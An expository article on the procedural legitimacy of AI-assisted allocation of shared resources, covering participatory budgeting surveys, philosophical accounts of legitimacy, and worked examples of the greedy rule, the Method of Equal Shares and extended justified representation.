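# Procedural legitimacy for AI systems that allocate shared resources

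## What procedural legitimacy means when a system divides shared resources

A decision has procedural legitimacy when the way it was made gives the people affected a reason to accept it, even if they wanted something else. Political scientists developed the idea for governments and elections, and psychologists for courts and the police, but it applies to any division of a shared resource, such as a city's money. AI systems can now do part of this work by writing the rule that turns preferences into shares, learning such a rule from people's votes, or casting votes for people who don't vote. Much of the evidence on how people judge such rules comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend a set part of a public budget.

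Residents of the Swiss town of Aarau voted in June 2023 on how to spend 50,000 francs. They spread points over the projects they liked, and an algorithm chose the winners using the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget that can pay only for projects that voter supports. Seventeen projects won, at an average cost of about 2,900 francs. Most cities use a greedy rule instead, which funds projects in order of votes received and skips any that no longer fit the budget. With the same ballots, that rule would have funded seven projects, at an average cost of about 7,100 francs.

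Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, surveyed residents after the result was known. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average answer was 8.41 for "I accept the outcome", 6.44 for "I am satisfied with the outcome", and 5.82 for the statement that the outcome accurately represented the will of Aarau's citizens. Of some 3,500 people invited, 808 responded and 343 answered these items, so the averages describe only the residents who chose to answer.

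### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The Aarau figures measure perceived legitimacy, which is how far the people affected regard a procedure or decision as fair and acceptable. Normative legitimacy is whether a procedure has a justified claim on people's acceptance, whatever they think of it. A procedure can have either kind without the other. A council could win wide acceptance for a rigged count by hiding the rigging, and people could distrust an honest count because nobody explained it. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword for a related reason: people want a fair hearing so much that an authority can exploit the wish, for instance by staging a hearing that it means to ignore. A high survey score therefore doesn't establish that a rule deserves acceptance, nor does proving that the rule has some attractive property show that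 residents will put up with it.

Surveys often ask about fairness, trust and satisfaction alongside legitimacy. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) defines perceived fairness as people's judgment that a procedure or outcome meets the norms they already hold, and political trust as confidence that institutions act competently and ethically. Satisfaction is how much someone likes the result. A resident might trust the town clerk, think the counting rule unfair, and still be delighted because the playground she voted for won. Legitimacy depends on whether she would have accepted the result if the playground had lost. The gap of almost two points between acceptance and satisfaction in Aarau suggests that many residents can distinguish the two.

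### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve problems for the people. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third, throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the two: its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. A resident might put them as follows for a town budget.

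- Input: "Could people like me propose projects and vote, and did our votes affect the result?"
- Throughput: "Did the town count the votes by a fair rule, and can I find out how?"
- Output: "Did the money go to things the town needs?"

Schmidt treats transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, which also requires a forum that can examine the decision-makers. By that standard, a city that publishes the code of its counting program has made the count transparent, but someone must still be answerable to such a forum for the count.

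The three kinds of legitimacy do not substitute for one another equally well. On Schmidt's account, good policy can partly make up for thin participation, and wide participation can partly make up for mediocre policy. Poor throughput, meaning corrupt, incompetent or biased handling, undermines a decision however many people took part, while even impeccable throughput does little to rescue a bad result or a vote that few could join. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) again calls throughput indispensable but no substitute for the other two.

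Hänggli Fricker and colleagues tested whether residents themselves draw these distinctions, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which survey answers rise and fall together. In Ehrendingen, a Swiss municipality that votes on its ordinary annual budget by simple majority, all the answers formed a single group: people who thought the vote fair also tended to report influence over it and to accept it. The same happened among 90 students in Fribourg who judged invented budget decisions. In Aarau the answers split into two groups, one combining input and output and the other containing throughput, and the researchers conclude that an unfamiliar procedure prompts people to judge its parts separately. The evidence for this is thin. The Aarau "throughput" items asked whether the money should have gone to fewer, more expensive projects and whether the winning projects were too similar.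 Both concern the make-up of the result at least as much as the conduct of the vote, and both are complaints while the other items are praise, so the wording alone could have produced the split.

### What people look for in a procedure

Psychologists first studied the subject in courtroom disputes. Thibaut and Walker proposed in 1975 that the parties to a dispute care whether the process is fair, regardless of the verdict. They distinguished process control, the chance to present one's evidence, from decision control, a say over the final ruling. Later studies found that process control matters more to people, and some found that it alone matters. In a budget vote, each resident has very little decision control because they cast one ballot among thousands. Any process control they have comes mainly from proposing projects and arguing for them.

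Leventhal's longer list, from 1980, has six criteria. A fair procedure treats everyone alike and does so over time (consistency), keeps out favouritism (bias suppression), reaches good decisions (accuracy) and allows mistakes to be corrected (correctability). It also involves the people affected (representation) and respects general moral standards (ethicality). An algorithm that applies one formula to every ballot easily achieves consistency. Correctability is harder, because a resident who suspects an error needs a person with the power to reopen the count.

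In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) tested both sets of ideas on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things contributed independently to their sense of fair treatment: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, people's chance to put their case, the quality of the decisions, whether errors could be found and corrected, and whether the authorities showed bias. The weight of each varied with the situation but hardly at all with the kind of person. Tyler later grouped such criteria under two headings, set out in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*: the fairness of decision-making, which covers voice and neutrality, and the fairness of personal treatment, which covers trust and respect. Effort, honesty and respect are qualities of people, so when software allocates resources, residents can look for them only in the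 officials who chose the software and who answer questions about it.

Researchers also separate procedural justice from distributive justice, which Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) define as the perceived fairness of decision outcomes. *Justice at the millennium*, a meta-analysis of 183 studies of fairness in organisations, found that the different kinds of justice were moderately to highly related, but that each explained something the others did not.

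### Why the losers' acceptance is the harder test

People who got what they wanted from a decision have a reason to accept it regardless of the procedure. Procedural legitimacy has to give the others a reason to accept it too. In the 2020 Ehrendingen survey, 192 respondents had voted for the budget that passed and 23 had not. When asked to rate the fairness of the same vote on an eleven-point scale, the winners gave a median answer of 9 and the losers a median of 3. Only eight losers rated the process as fair overall. They did not accept the result significantly more than the losers who thought it unfair, but the groups were so small that the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

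*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) explains why procedures may increase acceptance less than the courtroom research implies. A procedure changes how fair people think the process was, and that judgment changes their willingness to accept the decision. The total effect is the product of these two effects. If a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.4 points, say, and each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5 points, the procedure adds only 0.2 points of acceptance. The outcome affects acceptance directly and also influences how fair people think the process was, as it seems to have done in Ehrendingen.

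Esaiasson and colleagues measured all these effects together in 27 main experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In nine of them, they gave school classes an average of about $290 and had each class decide, by a randomly assigned procedure, whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. Getting one's way was by far the strongest influence on acceptance. The experiments compared procedures that democratic governments already use, such as referendums, elected representatives and expert administrators, so they don't show how people would react to a much less familiar procedure.

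In the survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who had preferred another outcome. Haenggli Fricker and Weil (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, found that letting citizens set the agenda and vote raised the perceived legitimacy of participatory budgeting but did not change the gap between winners and losers. Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, put more weight on process and report that participation and transparency matter to citizens independently of the policy. These findings are compatible because a good procedure can raise everyone's acceptance somewhat while losers remain much less accepting than winners.

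### From Porto Alegre to online votes

Participatory budgeting began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, Brazil, as a project of the left-wing Workers' Party. The first Brazilian processes typically had no voting stage, and residents settled the list of projects through discussion at a series of meetings (Rey and Maly, 2023, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*). The practice has since spread from roughly a hundred Brazilian cities to more than 7,000 jurisdictions (Flanigan and Volić, 2026, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*). Greensboro, North Carolina, sets aside about $100,000 for each city district, while Paris allocated around 75 million euros in 2023.

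Over the past decade, much of the process has moved online. Yang and colleagues note that digital platforms let cities such as Helsinki, Madrid and Barcelona collect far more votes and use more complex ballots and counting rules. But residents with weak digital skills may drop out, and voters must trust the security of a system they cannot observe.

A participatory budgeting cycle often takes a year. Residents first propose projects, at neighbourhood meetings or on a website. In the shortlisting stage, as Aziz and Shah (2020) describe it in *Participatory Budgeting*, focus groups develop the ideas into feasible plans, and experts vet them and estimate their costs. Flanigan and Volić stress how much this stage shapes the final result and how little researchers have studied it. Some cities already use machine-learning tools at this stage to classify, summarise and filter proposals. The shortlisted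 projects then go on the ballot, which can be long; Warsaw's city-wide vote of 2023 had 138. Aggregation turns the ballots into a list of winners that fits the budget. Finally, the municipality implements the winning projects and reports to residents on progress.

Ballots come in several formats:

- On an approval ballot the voter marks each project they support, without ranking them, and most cities cap the number of marks, at 3 in Rome in 2019 and 15 in Warsaw.
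- A knapsack ballot lets the voter choose any set of projects whose total cost stays within the budget; *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports its official use in Boston's 2016 youth vote.
- A threshold ballot asks the voter to approve every project worth at least a stated amount to them, a format that theorists favour and cities do not use.
- A cumulative ballot gives the voter points to spread over projects, 5 of them in Strasbourg.
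- A ranking ballot asks for an order of preference, usually among a few projects, such as 3 in Kraków.
- A rating ballot asks for a score for each project.

Approval ballots are the most common format but carry little information. Rey and Maly observe that a blank next to a project may mean rejection or indifference. Point-based ballots show how strongly a voter feels, though *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (2020) acknowledges that they require more effort from voters. Ballots in any format are only partial evidence of what voters want, so any algorithm that uses them works from incomplete information.

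### Four jobs for an AI system, and two meanings of approval

The least contentious job for a system is to apply a rule that others chose. Aarau's count was an example, although it needed only ordinary software. People had picked a published rule, and anyone with the ballots could repeat the calculation. A resident who objects can dispute the choice of rule or check the arithmetic.

An AI system that writes the allocation rule takes over part of the choice of how to divide resources. Officials might state their aims and receive a procedure that no city has used. Residents then have reason to ask who examined the procedure before the vote, and whether anyone at the town hall can explain why it funded one project over another.

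In a third arrangement, the system learns the rule from people's approval. It proposes ways to divide the money, people vote on them or rate them, and training adjusts the system so that its later proposals win more support. Nobody has to write the rule down. But approval becomes weaker evidence that a division is defensible, because a system trained to win votes will tend to win them either way. This makes the gap between perceived and normative legitimacy a practical problem.

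In the fourth job, an AI stand-in casts a predicted ballot for someone who did not vote, and a conventional rule may then count it with the other ballots. This creates a problem of input legitimacy, because even a perfectly accurate prediction gives the absent resident neither process control nor decision control in Thibaut and Walker's sense.

"Approval" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. On an approval ballot, it is a mark next to a project, which a fixed rule counts once. As a training signal, it is any vote, rating or choice that developers use to change how a system later behaves. Either can occur without the other, as when a city runs approval ballots without AI or a developer trains an allocation system on star ratings.

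## Arguments about what makes an allocation rule legitimate

A developer who trains an allocation system on star ratings learns which divisions people like, but not whether being liked makes a division legitimate. Political philosophers have long debated that question for governments, courts and hospitals. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with that philosophy. The main philosophical positions trace legitimacy to different sources, such as a fair procedure or good results, so the same system can be legitimate under one position and illegitimate under another.

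### Fair procedures

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to the justice of its result. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference book on his work, gives his examples:

- In perfect procedural justice, a standard for the just result exists independently of the procedure, and the procedure guarantees that result. When two people share a cake and one cuts while the other chooses, each gets at least half by their own estimate.
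- In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, and some trials fail.
- In pure procedural justice, no independent standard exists, and a fair procedure makes its result just. Anyone may justly win a lottery in which every ticket has an equal chance.

If eight families with equal claims apply for one free nursery place, any result of a fair lottery is just. But if one family needs the place far more than the others, that family should get it, and a lottery would pick them only one time in eight. Budget votes involve both kinds of decision. Nothing outside the vote determines whether a town should prefer a skate park to a rose garden, but if the school boiler is about to fail, a procedure that leaves it unrepaired has produced the wrong result.

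Pure proceduralists treat political decisions as more like the lottery than the trial. Their argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces through several authors, has four steps:

1. People disagree deeply about which result is best, and they share no standard that could settle the disagreement.
2. They need a decision anyway.
3. A fair procedure gives nobody's view more weight than anybody else's.
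4. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept the result, whatever it is.

The philosopher David Estlund objects that fairness alone cannot make a procedure legitimate, because flipping a coin is fair too. A town could draw its winning projects from a hat without reading the ballots and still treat every resident equally. One reply comes from Thomas Christiano's argument that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Others add that democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. By this standard, an AI-designed rule that counts every ballot equally may still not be legitimate if the developer's choice of training data influences the result more than any resident can.

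Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that if only the procedure mattered, a respectful process in which everyone took part would justify a decision with plainly bad consequences. He therefore prefers a mixed view, on which both procedure and outcome count.

### Good results

On an outcome view, a procedure's authority comes from the quality of its decisions. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the purely instrumental account*, holds that when democratic government is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. By the same reasoning, a machine that produced better consequences would be preferable to democratic government.

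Estlund constructed an argument of this kind in order to show where it leads. Danaher sets it out as follows:

1. Public decisions have better and worse outcomes, independently of the procedure, and we should judge procedures by them.
2. Some people know better than others which outcomes are good.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
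4. Decision-making is therefore more likely to be legitimate when authority rests with them.

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, explain its appeal: public policy is important and complex, so, other things being equal, it is better for competent people to make it. They also note that most democratic theorists consider epistocracy unjustifiable. Replacing "some people" with "some systems" turns Estlund's argument into a case for government by machine.

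Outcome views can also favour ordinary voting. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But a system that was right 99 per cent of the time would still be more accurate than the majority in the larger group.

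Critics reply that knowing the answer does not confer a right to rule. A nutritionist may know better than you what you should eat without having the right to decide what you eat. In *Political authority and expertise*, Peter discusses a version of this objection, on which a person's orders can replace other people's judgment only if that person has the standing to hold them accountable for obeying. Joseph Raz, who ties legitimate authority to helping people act on reasons they already have, answers that the objection shows only that knowledge is insufficient for authority, and that it could still be necessary.

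The first premise has a more specific problem when applied to shared budgets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter also argues that knowledge often doesn't settle political decisions. A good model might forecast how many people would use a playground and how many a reading room, but no forecast determines how much children's play matters compared with pensioners' reading. The outcome view is therefore more persuasive for subordinate tasks with checkable answers, such as estimating a project's cost, than for dividing the budget.

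Another objection, made by Rawls and Jeremy Waldron, is that an appeal to total benefit convinces only those who stand to gain. Christopher Wellman's account of the state suggests an answer, which is that helping other people in need can justify a sacrifice. That may persuade a resident who loses a flower bed to a flood barrier, but not one who loses it so that someone else can have a flower bed.

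*The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) contends that a liberal state depends on officials with different judgments who resist one another, and that this friction guards against tyranny. This argument matters even to someone who cares only about consequences, because a system that performs well this year could remove that friction and leave the city without a protection it needs later.

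### Reasons that the public can examine

The allocation problem is severe in health services because money spent on one patient's treatment is unavailable for another's. In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a framework for these decisions, now known as accountability for reasonableness. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the framework assumes that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles of fair distribution. Daniels concludes that when people cannot agree on principles, legitimacy has to come from a fair process.

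*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, defines four conditions that a legitimate priority-setting process must meet. Publicity requires that decisions and the reasons for them be open to the public. Relevance requires that the reasons be ones that fair-minded people would agree bear on the case, where fair-minded people are those who seek terms they can justify to each other. The appeals condition requires a way to challenge decisions and revise them in light of new considerations. Enforcement requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that the other three conditions are met.

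Suppose a city adopts a neural network, trained on past votes, that picks winning projects from ballots by a rule nobody can state in words. The city can publish the winners, the training data and the network's millions of numbers. It can also publish its reason for adopting the network, perhaps that it satisfied more voters in tests. But it can't publish why a proposed cycle path lost, so it meets the publicity condition only in part.

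Relevance is harder still, because nobody can judge whether an unstated reason is relevant. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* evaluated a strategy for managing hospital waiting times. The strategy's expert panels tried to use justifiable factors, including scientific evidence, and mostly relied on similar rationales, but they never made those rationales explicit or applied them consistently. The public took no part in the decisions. The evaluators, who could at least have asked the panels for their reasons, judged the relevance condition only partially satisfied.

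An appeal could still correct the network's inputs. A resident might show that the city had entered the wrong cost for the cycle path, and officials could then run the program again. She couldn't show that the network had misapplied its rule, because nobody knows what the rule is. If a review panel overruled the network for its own reasons, those reasons would justify the new decision. A regulator could forbid changes to the network during the vote and require hearings, but it couldn't make the city disclose reasons that the city doesn't have.

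A lottery can meet the conditions even though, like the learned rule, it provides no reason why one family won the nursery place. Officials can state the lottery's rule, explain why equal claims deserve equal chances, and let anyone inspect the draw. The learned rule fails the conditions because officials have no such statement of it to defend.

Critics also question the framework's fairness. In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) argues that the framework gives too large a role to cost-effectiveness calculations, which can sacrifice individuals for groups, and relies on intuition to settle frequent conflicts between values. In *Priority Setting in Health Care*, Nunes and Rego (2013) likewise ask whether a process that meets the four conditions is fair as well as legitimate. Daniels's starting point suggests the reply that any extra principle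 protecting individuals would itself be open to dispute. This reply only partly succeeds, because a disputed limit on sacrificing people may still be better than none.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms that structure and limit what people can do within it. He separates two complaints. Hiddenness concerns the secret collection and use of people's data, and is mainly a matter of privacy. Opacity concerns systems whose workings people can't understand even when nobody is concealing anything. His argument is about opacity:

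1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns items to whatever shelf space is free. Workers know the company does this to save space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks it isn't enough for citizens to understand a government system's purpose in this way. They must also be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions, though they needn't understand every detail. Trade secrecy, machine learning and the complicated older programs underlying any new one make this difficult.

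The argument is compatible with some computer counts. A greedy rule, for example, is an algorithm that most residents can follow. With a learned rule, residents still vote, so the main problem is that the count is harder to understand. Using an AI to stand in for an absent voter also weakens participation.

Danaher doesn't recommend scrapping such systems. They can improve results, such as by spotting tax evasion, and he takes seriously the suggestion that they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, though programmers can build in their own biases. He also doesn't expect human review to solve the problem. A reviewer can't assess reasoning that no human can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, the public depends on a new epistocracy, or rule by those with superior knowledge. People already defer to experts on many decisions, but he regards this as a compromise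 that we should overcome if we can.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy. Volkov argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them. He concludes that the case against algocracy, or rule by algorithms, needs a new basis. His argument applies more strongly to a government that consists only of algorithms than to a city that buys an algorithm, because city officials still have obligations to residents when they choose software to divide the budget.

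### To whom officials owe an explanation

The political philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that people who govern others must justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and their right to use it at all. A wise allocation meets only the first demand. Procedural legitimacy meets the second, through limits on power, consistent rules that people know in advance, and ways to contest decisions and replace those responsible. The right to use power at all comes from democratic authorisation.

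From this Lazar derives a publicity requirement, under which members of the community must be able to determine whether their rulers meet these standards. He imagines a town that uses a computer to select 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people selected and keeps no record. None of the constables can prove they were appointed, and he concludes that the attempt to give them authority has failed.

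Lazar argues that equality between rulers and ruled depends partly on how people understand their relationship, so a government isn't treating you as an equal if you can't tell whether it is. This is his answer to the objection that an honest count remains honest even if nobody can check it.

Officials owe explanations primarily to the political community, and these must be clear enough for a reasonably competent citizen to understand. They can often explain the decision system as a whole instead of every decision, and they don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. If a budget rule is learned from data, residents would need to know what data the developers used, whether changing a few ballots would have changed the winners, and whether an equally good version of the model would have chosen differently. They would also need a record of who built the system and on whose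 authority.

Such explanations can expose serious faults. Australia's "Robodebt" program sent thousands of debt notices to people it classified as having received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the program averaged people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

A city could disclose everything on that list and still not satisfy Lazar, who also wants clear rules that people know in advance. The city can't announce the network's rule if it can't be put into words, but it could partly fix this by setting and announcing limits on the network, such as a minimum share for each district.

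One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, because a patient would choose a treatment nobody can explain over an explainable one that works less well. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually share an interest with their doctors and have good reason to trust them. Those conditions are often missing when institutions use computers to govern. They are not all met in a budget vote, where no trial could establish the correct division.

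Human motives are also obscure, but an institution can report its procedure, evidence and stated reasons without knowing them. Some systems need secrecy to prevent manipulation, and officials can explain those systems to the public's representatives in private.

### Whether majority preference is enough

One simple argument is that a resource belongs to the people who share it, so they may choose how to divide it, and a rule is legitimate because most of them prefer it. On this view, an AI that learned a sharing rule from players' votes could earn legitimacy by winning their votes.

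The claim resembles the sociologist Max Weber's account, which equates legitimacy with people's belief in it. Weber was explaining why people obey, not what they ought to accept. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing it is legitimate.

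In a town where 600 people live on the hill and 400 in the valley, a rule that spends the entire budget on the hill could win by 600 votes to 400 every year. Consent doesn't justify the rule for the valley, because its residents never consented. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that outvoted citizens could learn from the result that they had been mistaken about the common good, but the valley residents aren't mistaken about wanting a playground within walking distance. A defender of majority rule could require a majority in both places, or ask people to choose the rule before they know where they will live. Either change would help, but legitimacy would then depend on the conditions of the choice as well as the number of supporters.

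People can also accept a rule because of how it is presented. If a system trained on votes controls both the division and its description, training rewards more persuasive descriptions as well as better divisions. Persuasion is part of ordinary politics too, so it doesn't by itself invalidate a preference. The relevant test, which researchers can run, is whether people keep the preference after seeing a neutral description and a good case for a rival rule.

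Residents who prefer a learned rule to the greedy rule might prefer equal shares to both if they knew about that option. Even residents who know all the options may not collectively favour one rule. Suppose a third of residents rank three rules A-B-C, another third B-C-A, and the rest C-A-B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whoever chooses which two rules to compare can determine which one wins.

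Lazar adds that consent carries little moral weight when it is uninformed or when refusing is not a reasonable option, and that one person can't consent to burdens that fall on another. Requiring people to know every alternative would invalidate every election, but a city could reasonably be expected to show residents what the main rival rules would have funded with the same ballots.

Majority preference is more convincing as one part of the case for an allocation rule than as the whole case. Residents who vote to adopt a rule after seeing the alternatives authorise it publicly and can later withdraw their support, whereas a favourable survey neither authorises the rule nor gives residents a way to withdraw support.

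### What each position counts as evidence

The positions differ on which findings would support a rule, and some findings that impress one side would leave another unmoved.

| Position | Evidence in a rule's favour | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pure proceduralism | Residents had an equal say, and officials followed the agreed procedure | Residents like the winning projects |
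| Outcome view | People fared better than they would have under rival rules | The count was impeccable |
| Accountability for reasonableness | Officials published relevant reasons, and appeals could change decisions | The rule is popular |
| Danaher's argument | Residents can take part, and can examine the factors behind a result | The system is accurate |
| Lazar's argument | A competent citizen can check how the system decides and who authorised it | The allocation was wise |
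| Majority preference | Most people choose the rule over rivals that they understand | The rule has a proven fairness property |

Researchers therefore take a side, perhaps unintentionally, when they choose what to measure. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 studies that assessed how health organisations set priorities. Eleven judged the process by procedural conditions alone, two by consequences alone, and three by both.

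## How voting rules turn ballots into a budget, and what they guarantee

A city can get some evidence about its counting rule without a survey. Mathematicians can prove that a rule protects certain groups of voters whatever ballots people cast, and residents can follow the count by hand on a small example. Most of these proofs concern proportionality, which means that voters who agree can decide a share of the budget that matches the size of their group.

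### The budgeting problem

A budgeting problem consists of a list of projects and their costs, a budget b, and ballots from n voters. On an approval ballot, voter i marks a set of projects A(i). An outcome W is a set of projects whose total cost doesn't exceed b. An allocation rule is any procedure that takes the costs, ballots and budget and returns an outcome, including a procedure written by a language model. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) studies rules that language models write.

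Approval ballots don't record how much a voter gains from a project, so researchers have to assume a measure, and their choice matters a great deal. The count measure is the number of funded projects the voter approved. The cost measure is the total amount spent on those projects, which assumes that people gain more from expensive projects than from cheap ones.

Suppose ten residents share a budget of 100 and vote on four projects.

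| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Voters 1 to 6 | 10 |
| B | 40 | Voters 1 to 5 | 8 |
| C | 30 | Voters 7 to 10 | 7.5 |
| D | 30 | Voters 5 and 6 | 15 |

### The greedy rule

The greedy rule funds projects in order of votes, so it funds A first, with six votes, which leaves 40 in the budget. B has five votes and costs exactly 40, so it uses up the rest of the budget. Voters 7 to 10 get nothing, although they are 40 per cent of the voters and C would have used only 30 per cent of the budget.

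The same thing can happen in a city. In *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron imagine a city of 400,000 people in four districts, with $400,000 to spend. Everyone votes only for projects in their own district. Northside has 120,000 residents, slightly more than any other district, so its projects get the most votes. Two of them use up the entire budget, leaving nothing for the other 280,000 people.

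Many cities avoid this by dividing the money among districts beforehand and holding a separate vote in each. That protects districts, but not groups whose members live all over the city, such as cyclists or parents of young children. Officials must also assign a project on a boundary to one district, so residents across the street can't vote for it.

### Equal shares

The Method of Equal Shares protects groups without anyone having to define them in advance. With the count measure, it works as follows:

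1. Give each voter an equal share of the budget, b/n. The money is only a bookkeeping device, and voters never handle it.
2. For each unfunded project, check whether its supporters have enough money left between them to cover the cost. If they do, find the lowest equal payment that would cover it. Supporters who have less than that pay whatever they have left.
3. Fund the project with the lowest payment, and deduct the payments.
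4. Repeat until no remaining project's supporters can afford it.

In the example, each voter starts with 10. Project A would cost its supporters 10 each, which is all they have, while B would cost its supporters 8 each and C 7.5 each. Voters 5 and 6 cannot afford D because they have only 20 between them. The town funds C first because it costs the least per supporter, leaving voters 7 to 10 with 2.5 each. It then funds B at 8 each, leaving voters 1 to 5 with 2 each.

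Voter 6 still has 10. The supporters of A now have 20 in total, short of 60, and the supporters of D have 12, short of 30. The count stops with 30 unspent.

The rule extends to ballots on which voters give scores. If u(i, c) is the value of project c to voter i, and m(i) is the money that voter has left, the town looks for the smallest price per unit of value, ρ, at which the payments cover the cost:

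Σ min(m(i), ρ × u(i, c)) = cost(c), summed over all voters.

With the count measure, u is 1 for an approved project and 0 for any other, so ρ is the payment in step 2.

Equal shares leaves money unspent because the money ends up split among voters who want different projects. In the extreme case, two voters want different projects that each cost the full budget, and the rule funds neither. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) reports that on real ballots the rule spent an average of only 45 per cent of the budget. Peters and colleagues point out that a city may be happy to carry the rest over to next year's vote. But if the money came from a grant that must be spent or returned, the city needs a way to spend what is left.

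The simplest completion step is to fund further projects in order of votes, skipping any that cost more than the money left. With 30 left, A is too expensive but D fits exactly. The funded projects are then B, C and D, and every voter voted for at least one of them.

Add1 is a more elaborate completion step. Officials raise every voter's share by one unit and rerun the count, repeating this until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. They then keep the last result that fits. In the example, shares of 11 to 16 still fund only C and B. At 17, the supporters of A have 62 left after paying for B, so they can afford A too, but the three projects together cost 130, so officials return to C and B. Add1U then spends any remaining money in order of votes, which funds D.

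Neither kind of completion weakens the guarantees discussed below. Adding projects can't reduce what any group already has, and a larger pretend budget only entitles groups to more.

### When the most popular project loses

Project A lost even though six of the ten voters wanted it, more than wanted any other project, while D won with two votes. This is the rule's main legitimacy problem, because most people expect the project with the most votes to win, and A's disappointed supporters are a majority.

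The town can honestly tell A's six supporters that A would have taken all their money, and that five of them had already spent most of theirs on B, which they also wanted. All six still got something. But this explanation will satisfy them only if they accept that each voter should control an equal share of the money. They may have come to the vote believing it fair for the project with the most supporters to win.

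The result also depends on the count measure. Under the cost measure, supporters pay in proportion to the project's cost, so the price per unit of value is 1 divided by the number of supporters, as long as they can all pay equally. The rule therefore considers projects in order of votes. The town funds A first, at 10 each, which leaves voters 1 to 6 with nothing. Voters 7 to 10 then buy C. The count stops with 10 unspent, and no other project fits. Every voter supports a funded project, and the project with the most votes has won. Peters and colleagues recommended the cost measure to Aarau and to Wieliczka in Poland because it keeps the order of selection close to the vote totals that residents are used to.

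Greedy selection would also reject A if officials ranked projects by votes per unit of cost instead of by votes. They would fund C, then B, then D. In this example, A's defeat depends more on how the town values cheap projects than on the decision to give voters equal shares.

Even with the cost measure, equal shares can leave a popular project unfunded. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues found an example in the ballots from a 2020 vote in Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze. Residents could choose between modernised sports facilities, which had 403 supporters and cost the entire budget, and a plant sculpture, which had 11 supporters and cost about 2 per cent of it. Those 11 people made up 2.7 per cent of the voters, so their shares of the budget were enough to pay for the sculpture. Equal shares would have funded it and left too little for the sports facilities, so 97 per cent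 of voters would have got nothing.

### Extended justified representation

The Helenka result follows from extended justified representation (EJR), the guarantee that makes equal shares attractive. Under EJR, if a group of voters all approve the same set of projects, and the group's proportional share of the budget would pay for that set, then at least one member must have as many approved projects funded as the set contains.

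In symbols, let S be a group of voters and T a set of projects. S has a claim to T if

- every voter in S approves every project in T, and
- cost(T)/b ≤ |S|/n, where |S| is the number of voters in the group.

An outcome W satisfies EJR if, for every such S and T, some voter i in S approved at least |T| of the funded projects (|A(i) ∩ W| ≥ |T|).

Voters 7 to 10 can serve as S, and project C alone as T. All four approve C, which costs 30/100 of the budget, less than their 4/10 share of the electorate. EJR therefore requires funding at least one project that one of them approves. The greedy rule violates EJR because it funds A and B, which none of them approve. Equal shares funds C, so it meets the requirement for this group.

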